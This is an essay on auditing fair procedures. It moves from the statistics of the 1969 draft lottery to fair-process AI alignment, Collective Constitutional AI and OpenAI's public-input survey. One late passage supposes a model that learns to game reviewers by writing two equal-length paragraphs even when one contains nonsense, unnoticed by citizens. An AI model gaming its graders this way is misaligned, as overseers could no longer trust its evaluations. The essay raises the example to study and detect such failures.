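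Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, runs a simple test that Fienberg had suggested. It divides both the year and the draft numbers in half.

| | First 183 days of the year | Last 183 days of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Draft numbers 1 to 183 | 74 | 109 |
| Draft numbers 184 to 366 | 109 | 74 |

A random draw would put about 91.5 dates in each cell on average. By the same formula as before, the standard deviation is √(183 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 183/365) ≈ 4.8, so 74 is about 3.7 standard deviations below that average. Starr's version of the test gives a probability below 0.0005.

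Other tests give different probabilities for the same draw. Starr also calculates a correlation of −0.226 between a date's place in the year and its draft number. In a random draw, the correlation would be between −0.10 and 0.10 about 95 percent of the time. Two graduate students at the University of Wisconsin estimated the odds against the result at 50,000 to 1 (Rosenbaum, 1970, *Statisticians charge draft lottery was not random*). But LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*, which credits the calculation to Fienberg, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a comparison that divides the year into thirds. That test discards more information, since it treats the first date drawn and the hundredth as the same.

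The cause was probably poor mixing. Fienberg reprints a newspaper account of the preparations that the officer in charge told him was basically correct.

1. Two officers put the January dates into capsules, placed them in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider.
2. They poured the February capsules into the empty side and pushed them into the January ones with the divider. They did the same for each later month, so the January capsules went through this mixing 11 times and the December capsules only once.
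3. One officer shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Somebody later carried it back down.
4. On the day of the draw, they poured the capsules into the bowl and didn't stir them.
5. The people who drew the capsules mostly took them from the top.

Fienberg observes that this procedure could be expected to cause dates late in the year to be drawn early, or the reverse if the capsules had gone into the bowl the other way up. The officer didn't know which end of the box he had poured from, so we can predict a trend across the year from the account, but not its direction. The account also makes the statistical case much stronger, because it gives a reason to look at months in particular.

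The agency had also had a warning in its 1940 lottery, when officials poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about 100. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which Fienberg reports would happen by chance less than once in 15 × 10<sup>40</sup> times. The consequences were less serious because local boards had shuffled the men's registration cards before numbering them, so chance had already decided which man had which number. An auditor who finds a pattern in one step therefore still has to check whether another step made up for it.

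### The government's response

White House officials quickly accepted the explanation. Johnson and colleagues cite a memo of December 13, 1969, from which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, learned that the dates put in last had come out first. Kissinger passed this on to Nixon. Yet in early January Rosenbaum quoted a White House official who called the doubts "purely speculative" and ruled out another drawing.

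Some men challenged the lottery in court. A federal judge in Wisconsin refused to dismiss one challenge and said he saw a serious gap between the random selection Nixon had ordered and the result, according to *judge may call for new lottery* (1970). But in *United States v. Kotrlik* (1972), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the lottery had to be "statistically random". It agreed with the trial court that the draw was random in the ordinary sense, because it had no plan, purpose or pattern and no official had chosen anyone's number. The Ninth Circuit later relied on this decision to reject another man's complaint that his trial court had excluded expert testimony on the lottery.

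The monthly averages are hard to reconcile with "no pattern", but the court was right that the officials hadn't picked anyone. The averages are strong evidence of a breach if the procedure required every date to have the same chance of each number, and no evidence of one if it required only that nobody choose the order. Organisers who announce a "random" selection should therefore state the probabilities they mean.

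### The next drawing

The agency changed its method for the next lottery, on July 1, 1970. In advice prepared for a Senate hearing, the statistician John Tukey had warned that "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result" (quoted by Johnson and colleagues). He thought it had to be established from knowledge of the process. He also recommended combining several sources of chance, so that a fault in one would matter less. If two people toss coins and the result depends on whether the coins match, one fair coin is enough to make the result fair, even if the other has two heads.

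Rosenblatt and Filliben took part in the preparations as government statisticians and describe them in *Randomization and the Draft Lottery* (1971). They drew up 25 random orders of the dates and 25 random orders of the numbers 1 to 365 from published tables, using three dice to help select them, and sealed them in unmarked envelopes. Witnesses picked one envelope of each kind, and officials loaded the capsules in those orders. A third random order determined how the capsules went into two drums, one for dates and one for numbers. On the day of the draw, officials paired each date they drew with a number from the other drum.

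The drum of dates turned for an hour, but the other drum malfunctioned and turned for only half an hour. This mattered less than it would have in 1969, because its capsules were already in a random order. Rosenblatt and Filliben found no significant correlation between the order in which capsules entered each drum and the order in which they came out. When Starr repeated his half-year test on the new results, the probability was 0.50, so the pattern had gone.

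### False alarms

An auditor who runs enough tests will find something unusual in almost any honest lottery. A test with a 5 percent threshold raises a false alarm in one honest draw out of 20. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests on one draw, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent.

The 1969 draft lottery results can be grouped in many ways. The University of South Carolina's *DRAFT_LOTTERY* sorts them by day of the week as well as by month, arbitrarily assuming that January 1 was a Sunday. The men were born in different years, so these "Sundays" weren't real Sundays for most of them. A low average for one of the days would have no obvious meaning.

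A second draw on the same day is harder to judge. It ranked the letters of the alphabet to decide the order among men with the same birthday. Starr notes that only three of the first 13 letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet. In a random draw, either half would supply three or fewer about 1.7 percent of the time. That looks suspicious by the usual 5 percent standard, but someone could also have compared vowels with consonants, or common initials with rare ones, and each added comparison makes it more likely that a fair draw will look suspicious in some way.

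One simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The letters would no longer count as suspicious, but the birthdays would, since Starr's half-year test gave a probability below 0.0005. Choosing the tests before the draw is better still, because nobody can count all the patterns a person might have noticed afterwards.

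### Cheating without a trace

A corrupt process can also produce an ordinary result. In the lottery with 1,000 entrants, a clerk could replace one winner from group A with a friend from the same group, and the split between the groups wouldn't change. The organisers could even sell all 100 places and still give 50 to each group. An auditor could catch either fraud by recomputing the draw from a committed seed, but not by counting the winners in each group.

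An organiser who rigs every draw to split exactly 50–50 may eventually be caught, because five honest draws in a row would all split that way only about once in 240,000 attempts. But detecting this takes several draws, and an organiser who varied the split slightly would avoid suspicion.

### Procedures without a predicted distribution

We can seldom predict how the results of a fair deliberation or negotiation would be distributed. If 1,000 citizens choose policy B for an AI assistant by 540 votes to 460, nobody knows how likely that result was under a fair procedure, so the count alone is no reason to suspect the procedure was unfair.

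An auditor can still test some steps in the procedure. If the developer claims to have picked the 1,000 citizens at random from a population that is half women, the panel should contain about 500 women, with a standard deviation of about 16. A panel with 600 women would need explaining. But if the developer used a quota to guarantee 500 women, a balanced panel doesn't show whether the developer chose the individuals at random.

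An AI system that uses chance in its decisions would also be easier to test. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about aligning AI through fair procedures, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which requires some randomness in the system's decisions. One way to do this is a weighted lottery, in which a claim three times as strong as its rival should win about 300 of 400 decisions, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. If the stronger claim won 340, that would be 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number, even though an auditor couldn't call any single decision wrong.

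### When two citizens' panels disagree

Suppose a developer convenes two citizens' panels on the same question, and one chooses policy A while the other chooses policy B. There is little direct evidence on how often this would happen, because organisers usually convene only one panel on a question. But chance alone could easily produce such a disagreement. The table assumes that each panel is a random sample of a large population and takes a majority vote without discussion.

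| Support for B in the population | Chance that two panels of 101 disagree | Chance that two panels of 1,001 disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 45% | 18% |
| 55% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

Discussion could change these figures in either direction. Panels that hear the same evidence may move towards the same view, or a persuasive member may sway one panel away from the others' view. Without data from repeated panels, an auditor can't say how much disagreement to expect.

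If two panels choose different policies, and only one policy can meet an independent standard for the right policy, at least one panel got the answer wrong. If the target is purely procedural, neither panel did, just as two honest lotteries usually produce different winners without either having failed. The disagreement may still be a reason to use larger panels if people want the result to depend less on who happens to be selected.

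The developer has to announce in advance which panel's decision will count. Suppose each panel is equally likely to choose A or B, and a developer who prefers A keeps convening panels until one chooses it. With up to five panels, the developer gets A about 97 percent of the time. This procedure is rigged even if every panel does its work properly, and an auditor who sees only the last panel's records won't find out.

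Repeated panels can also provide the distribution of results that a single panel lacks. Suppose a developer runs eight panels and randomly assigns four to each of two facilitators. All four panels with the first facilitator choose A, and all four with the second choose B. If the facilitators made no difference, only 2 of the 70 possible assignments would match facilitators to choices this perfectly, a chance of about 3 percent. The auditor would have good reason to review recordings of the discussions, but wouldn't yet know which facilitator had influenced the panels, or whether both had.

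## How could an AI system aligned through a fair process be audited?

In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, two philosophers at Google, argue that AI systems should be aligned with principles that come from a fair process. Since 2023, AI companies have tried small versions of this idea by asking about a thousand members of the public at a time how a chatbot should behave. An auditor would have to examine how the organisers arrived at the principles, and then whether the chatbot follows them.

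### Gabriel and Keeling's account

Gabriel and Keeling start by criticising two popular alignment targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both are incomplete, because AI systems work in many settings and affect many people, and neither target gives enough guidance. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter pressing a tenant to move out. The landlord's intention is clear and a persuasive letter would help him, but the tenant has a claim too. Requiring the assistant to be harmless resolves this conflict only if someone has already decided how much pressure on a tenant counts as harm.

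Gabriel and Keeling also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind, because a developer owes a justification to everyone its system affects, including people with different beliefs about what is valuable. On their account, the developer could tell the tenant that its rule about such letters came from a process that treated tenants' claims fairly, without first having to win an argument about ethics.

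On the fair-process view, as LaCroix (2026) describes it in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the process must be inclusive, transparent and procedurally fair. An auditor could check who was able to take part, what the organisers published and whether the same rules applied to every contribution. Equal treatment needn't mean equal votes, however. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* considers cases where people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. A blind user arguably has a stronger claim than a sighted one over how an assistant describes pictures, so the organisers should say beforehand whether such claims will carry extra weight.

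*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the principles should result from a fair process of social deliberation and that people should also actively endorse them. If the target requires users' continuing endorsement, the survey in which 70 percent of users disliked the winning policy B would show that the assistant had missed the target.

Whether Gabriel and Keeling's account is purely procedural depends on what they mean by "public justification", a standard they think their approach meets. If principles meet it because a fair process produced them, the target is purely procedural. But if principles meet it only when affected people could reasonably accept them, the standard can be stated without mentioning the process actually used, and a fair vote could produce principles that fail it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises their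 view as requiring principles "based on fair processes amenable to public justification", which could mean that either the process or the principles must be justifiable to the public. Gabriel and Keeling's concern with what a developer can say to the people it affects seems to fit the second reading at least as well as the first.

Gabriel does set limits on outcomes in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. It argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, the system must support citizens' rights and promote "substantively fair outcomes", with particular attention to the worst-off. A developer who adopted both positions would set fixed limits on outcomes and use a fair process to settle the rest. An auditor needs to know whether the developer set such limits, because without them an outcome audit has no standard to apply.

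Gabriel and Keeling also want principles that are sensitive to context, and they think their account reveals neglected ways a system may stop being aligned. Their account seems to imply that an assistant could lose its alignment without any change to its software. Suppose patients and nurses agree that a hospital's assistant should report any mention of self-harm to staff. The vendor then sells the same assistant to a debt advice charity, whose clients took no part in the discussion. The reporting rule might be sensible for the charity, but no fair process has produced it for those clients. An auditor would therefore have to check where the assistant is used as well as how it behaves.

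### One fair design or another

Two processes that both look fair can lead to different principles. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested a device from Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind this "veil" were more likely than people who knew their position to choose principles for AI that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse such a choice on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater concern with fairness, not to political orientation or attitudes to risk.

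These results support using the veil if one already believes that an AI system should favour the worst-off. A developer with a purely procedural target can't use them that way, because by its standard neither group of participants chose the wrong principles. It needs another reason for its design, such as preventing people from tailoring rules to their own advantage. It should also announce the design before anyone chooses, since a developer who knows these results can predict how each design will influence the choice. An auditor could then check that participants behind the veil didn't know their positions.

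### Collective Constitutional AI

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) compares AI alignment with lawmaking in democracies, where people can contact legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. It concludes that current alignment techniques, with few exceptions, don't allow meaningful public participation. The exceptions it cites are work by Saffron Huang and colleagues (2024) and by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2025).

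Huang and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The organisers asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot, turned the results into a written "constitution" and trained a language model on it. An auditor would want to examine the choices the organisers made at each step.

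They first recruited a sample meant to resemble the adult population of the United States in age, gender, income and region. The published account describes these aims, but to check the recruitment, an auditor would also need the quotas, any screening questions and the number of people who were invited but didn't take part. The records couldn't settle whether it is fair to design the process so that Americans alone choose rules for a chatbot that people elsewhere also use.

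Participants then voted on short statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers supplied some initial examples and removed contributions they considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible, among other things. An auditor should read the removed statements, because a deleted statement cannot win. The auditor should check those removed as infeasible most closely, since a developer may be tempted to call an expensive request impossible.

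The organisers used a score called "group-aware consensus", rather than a simple vote count, to decide which statements to keep. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. A statement scores high only if every group tends to agree with it. For each group, Polis adds 1 to the number who agreed and divides the total by the number who voted plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. Here are two invented statements, each with 98 voters in each group.

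| | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 89 of 98 | 49 of 98 | 138 of 196 | 90/100 × 50/100 = 0.45 |
| Statement Y | 69 of 98 | 69 of 98 | 138 of 196 | 70/100 × 70/100 = 0.49 |

The statements are equally popular, but Y scores higher because its support is spread evenly. If the organisers kept only statements that scored at least 0.47, X would be dropped. Such a rule is reasonable because it prevents a large group from outvoting a small one on everything. But an auditor has to know when the organisers chose the rule and the cutoff, because someone who had already seen the votes could pick a cutoff that removed a statement they disliked. The auditor can easily check the scores because the organisers published the voting results.

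Next, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, a statement that the AI should not say racist or sexist things became an instruction to choose the response that is least racist and sexist. They published the finished constitution, so anyone can compare it with the statements. A full audit would trace every principle back to the votes behind it and check whether the meaning changed.

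Merging duplicate principles also affects how much influence an idea has. Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, draws principles from the text at random. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle and revises it. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences are used for further training. If five of a text's 50 principles express the same idea, that idea gets a tenth of the draws. Deciding which principles count as duplicates therefore changes the weight each idea gets, even though the participants never voted on weights.

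The training step is the hardest to audit. An auditor would want the exact file of instructions, the training records and evidence that both match the finished model. Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, and cryptographically proving the full training of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's statement that it trained the model on the published text.

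Anthropic also trained a second model on a constitution written by its own staff, which shared roughly half its ideas with the public one. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability.

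These results are encouraging for a developer who worries that public input will make a model worse. They are mostly irrelevant to an audit of a purely procedural target, because a model's skill at mathematics is little evidence of whether it follows rules the public chose. The bias test is more relevant, because the public constitution includes a principle about racism and sexism, but the test covers only a small part of that constitution.

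### OpenAI's survey

Eloundou and colleagues describe an exercise, published in August 2025, in which OpenAI compared the public's preferences with its existing Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank a model's possible answers to contested questions and explain their rankings. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. It also released the survey data.

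In this exercise, participants judged answers and OpenAI's staff worked out what the judgements implied for the text. For someone with no experience of writing rules, ranking answers is arguably easier than drafting rules, because they can see the consequences. But someone then has to interpret the rankings. If people prefer a short, cautious answer to a medical question, they may have liked its caution or its length, and each preference suggests a different rule. An auditor could use their written explanations to check which rule they had in mind.

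The survey is also distinctive because OpenAI made the final decisions. If participants support ten changes and the company adopts the six it likes, the public has influenced the resulting document, but different managers would have produced a different one from the same fair survey. A process auditor could confirm that OpenAI consulted people and reported what it did with their views, but couldn't certify the Model Spec as the result of a fair public choice. OpenAI did not design the survey as a binding vote. Anthropic's experiment came closer to that, although its organisers also moderated, merged and edited what participants submitted.

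Developers may want to simulate the people affected by a system because consulting a thousand of them takes time. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* describes a proposal by Levine and colleagues in which the developer models, in advance, the objections that affected people would raise. The paper treats this as a "soft" version of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's approach to justification, and notes that Habermas endorsed real discussion with those people. Simulated objections could help organisers prepare for a real discussion, but they can't replace one under a purely procedural target. The paper also reports that current simulations fail to meet standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

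### Testing behaviour against the public text

An auditor can compare a model's behaviour with the text that a fair process produced, as with policy B in the citizens' vote. This test is compatible with a purely procedural target because the text is a standard set by the procedure.

The public constitution in Anthropic's experiment included a principle favouring balanced, objective information that reflects all sides of a situation. Suppose a developer adopts this principle after a fair vote and promises that at least 90 percent of the assistant's answers on contested topics will satisfy it. An auditor collects 500 such answers and gives them to two reviewers. The first calls 60 one-sided and the second calls 80 one-sided, with only 45 answers in common.

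| | Second reviewer: one-sided | Second reviewer: balanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: one-sided** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **First reviewer: balanced** | 35 | 405 | 440 |
| **Total** | 80 | 420 | 500 |

The reviewers agree that 405 answers, or 81 percent, are balanced. If the 50 disputed answers also count as balanced, the figure is 91 percent. Whether the assistant keeps the promise therefore depends on how someone classifies those 50 answers. Hiring better reviewers may not help, because they may understand the principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

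*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that alignment by principles depends on judgement, because general principles don't determine how they apply in particular cases. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, a principle about reflecting all sides seems to favour giving the sceptics some space, while a principle about accuracy favours saying plainly that vaccines don't cause it. Publishing both principles doesn't settle which should prevail. In the abstract of Keeling's version of their paper, Gabriel and Keeling promise a "complete set of principles", while in the abstract for his Oxford talk Gabriel promises only a "fuller" one, a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

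For now, whoever labels the training examples decides how to weigh the principles against each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls annotators' latitude in judging which behaviour is better "alignment discretion". It examines two well-known datasets of human judgements about AI answers and describes how the annotators implicitly ranked some principles above others. In constitutional AI, the annotator is itself a model, so the way that model weighs principles also shapes the result. A developer could therefore hold a fair vote on the principles and still leave every hard case to an annotator nobody chose. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

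One remedy is to have the participants decide some hard cases themselves. Suppose that after choosing the text, they vote on which answer best fits it in each of 200 conversations. The organisers give 100 of these decisions to the developer for training, and an auditor keeps the other 100 secret. If the assistant later picks the participants' preferred answer in 83 of the secret cases, the auditor can estimate that it applies the text as the participants understand it about 83% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Because the participants made these decisions as part of the procedure, the auditor doesn't have to rely on their own view of what "balanced" means.

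The method takes more of participants' time, and 200 conversations can't represent everything people ask an assistant. The organisers would also have to choose the conversations fairly, perhaps by drawing them at random from real requests. But without a method like this, an auditor who disagrees with the developer about a hard case has only their own opinion to set against the developer's.

### Judging the text from outside

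An auditor might instead assess the quality of the AI's constitution. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring such a constitution on criteria from political theory and the design of national constitutions. It takes generality, clarity and coherence from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus from Rawls's idea that a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. Its other criteria include feasibility and constancy.

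Such scores don't test whether an assistant meets a purely procedural target. Suppose an ethicist lists ten values that any good constitution for an assistant should contain. The text that won a fair vote contains six of them and omits four, including concern for animals, so it scores 60 percent. If the developer's staff add the missing four, the score rises to 100 percent, but the assistant is then trained on a text that nobody voted for and no longer meets its target.

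The ethicist may be right about animals, and the developer could even decide after reading the list that a purely procedural target was a mistake. But until the developer changes the target, a low score is a criticism of the target and doesn't show that the assistant missed it.

Some of the criteria in *Beyond Preferences* are still useful to a process auditor. If a principle is so vague that reviewers can't tell whether an answer satisfies it, no one can check whether the developer carried out the final step. An auditor can report this lack of clarity without judging the principle's merits. An auditor can also check for consensus if the organisers promised to include only statements with broad support in every group, because that promise makes broad support part of the procedure.

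An auditor has to read the public text before interpreting the bias test in Anthropic's experiment. If the text has a principle against stereotyping, a high bias score is evidence that the model isn't following the text. Otherwise, the score measures the model against an outside standard.

### Agreement on a procedure may not be enough

LaCroix raises the most developed recent objection to fair-process alignment. He borrows the "principal-agent" framework from economics, which describes what can go wrong when a principal delegates work to an agent. He argues that an AI system can be misaligned because its formal objective is a poor stand-in for the real one, because people lack information about what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. Agreement on a procedure deals with only the third problem.

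Suppose citizens vote fairly for balanced answers. The developer can't train a model on "balance" directly, so it trains the model to get high marks from reviewers. If reviewers tend to give high marks to any answer with two paragraphs of equal length, the model may learn to write two equal paragraphs, even when one contains nonsense. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which a system trained on arrest records keeps sending officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most. The citizens may also be unable to discover any of this, since the developer controls the records and few citizens could interpret a neural network.

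The best reply is that these problems can arise in reaching any target, whereas Gabriel and Keeling's account is about which target to aim at. An assistant meant to follow its user's instructions can also learn from a poor proxy, and its user may also fail to notice. Calling the two-paragraph answers a failure requires a standard that they fail to meet, and under the fair-process account, that standard is the text citizens chose. If the specified procedure includes faithful implementation, a process auditor should fail the developer for the two equal paragraphs even though the vote was flawless.

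The reply also partly answers another of LaCroix's arguments. He claims that how misaligned a system is cannot, even in principle, be measured for sufficiently complex objectives, because the measurement would require a formal version of the true objective. If people could write that down, they could have trained the system on it. But a secret set of cases decided by the participants allows a rough measurement without a formula for balance. It measures agreement with their decisions on cases like those in the sample, which is less than LaCroix had in mind, but it would be enough to detect an assistant that had learned to write two equal paragraphs.

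This reply doesn't address LaCroix's further objection. He doubts that complete procedural legitimacy is possible in real institutions, because people with more power, expertise or information inevitably have more influence. In Anthropic's experiment, the organisers chose the platform, removed statements and edited the winning ones. In OpenAI's survey, the company decided which suggestions to accept. If such influence makes a process unfair, the text it produced was never a proper target, so following it faithfully achieves nothing.

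In a 2025 article summarised by their research group, MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality. They argue that these methods provide neither good enough grounds for believing that a controversial answer is correct nor political legitimacy for giving it. Someone whose only target is a fair process can accept the first point, since they never claimed that the process finds correct answers. The second is more damaging, because the process was supposed to provide legitimacy, and a thousand survey participants lack the authority of an elected legislature.

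A defender could answer that fairness comes in degrees and that a moderately fair process is better than a decision by the company's staff alone. This seems plausible, and LaCroix himself accepts that fair processes can reduce conflict over authority. He also recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. But degrees of fairness are harder to audit. An auditor can calculate that a bet has an expected gain of zero, but not how much editing by the organisers is compatible with a fair process. The organisers would have to set limits beforehand, for example that a moderator from outside the company must approve every deletion, and that the company will adopt the winning text unchanged or explain publicly why it has not.
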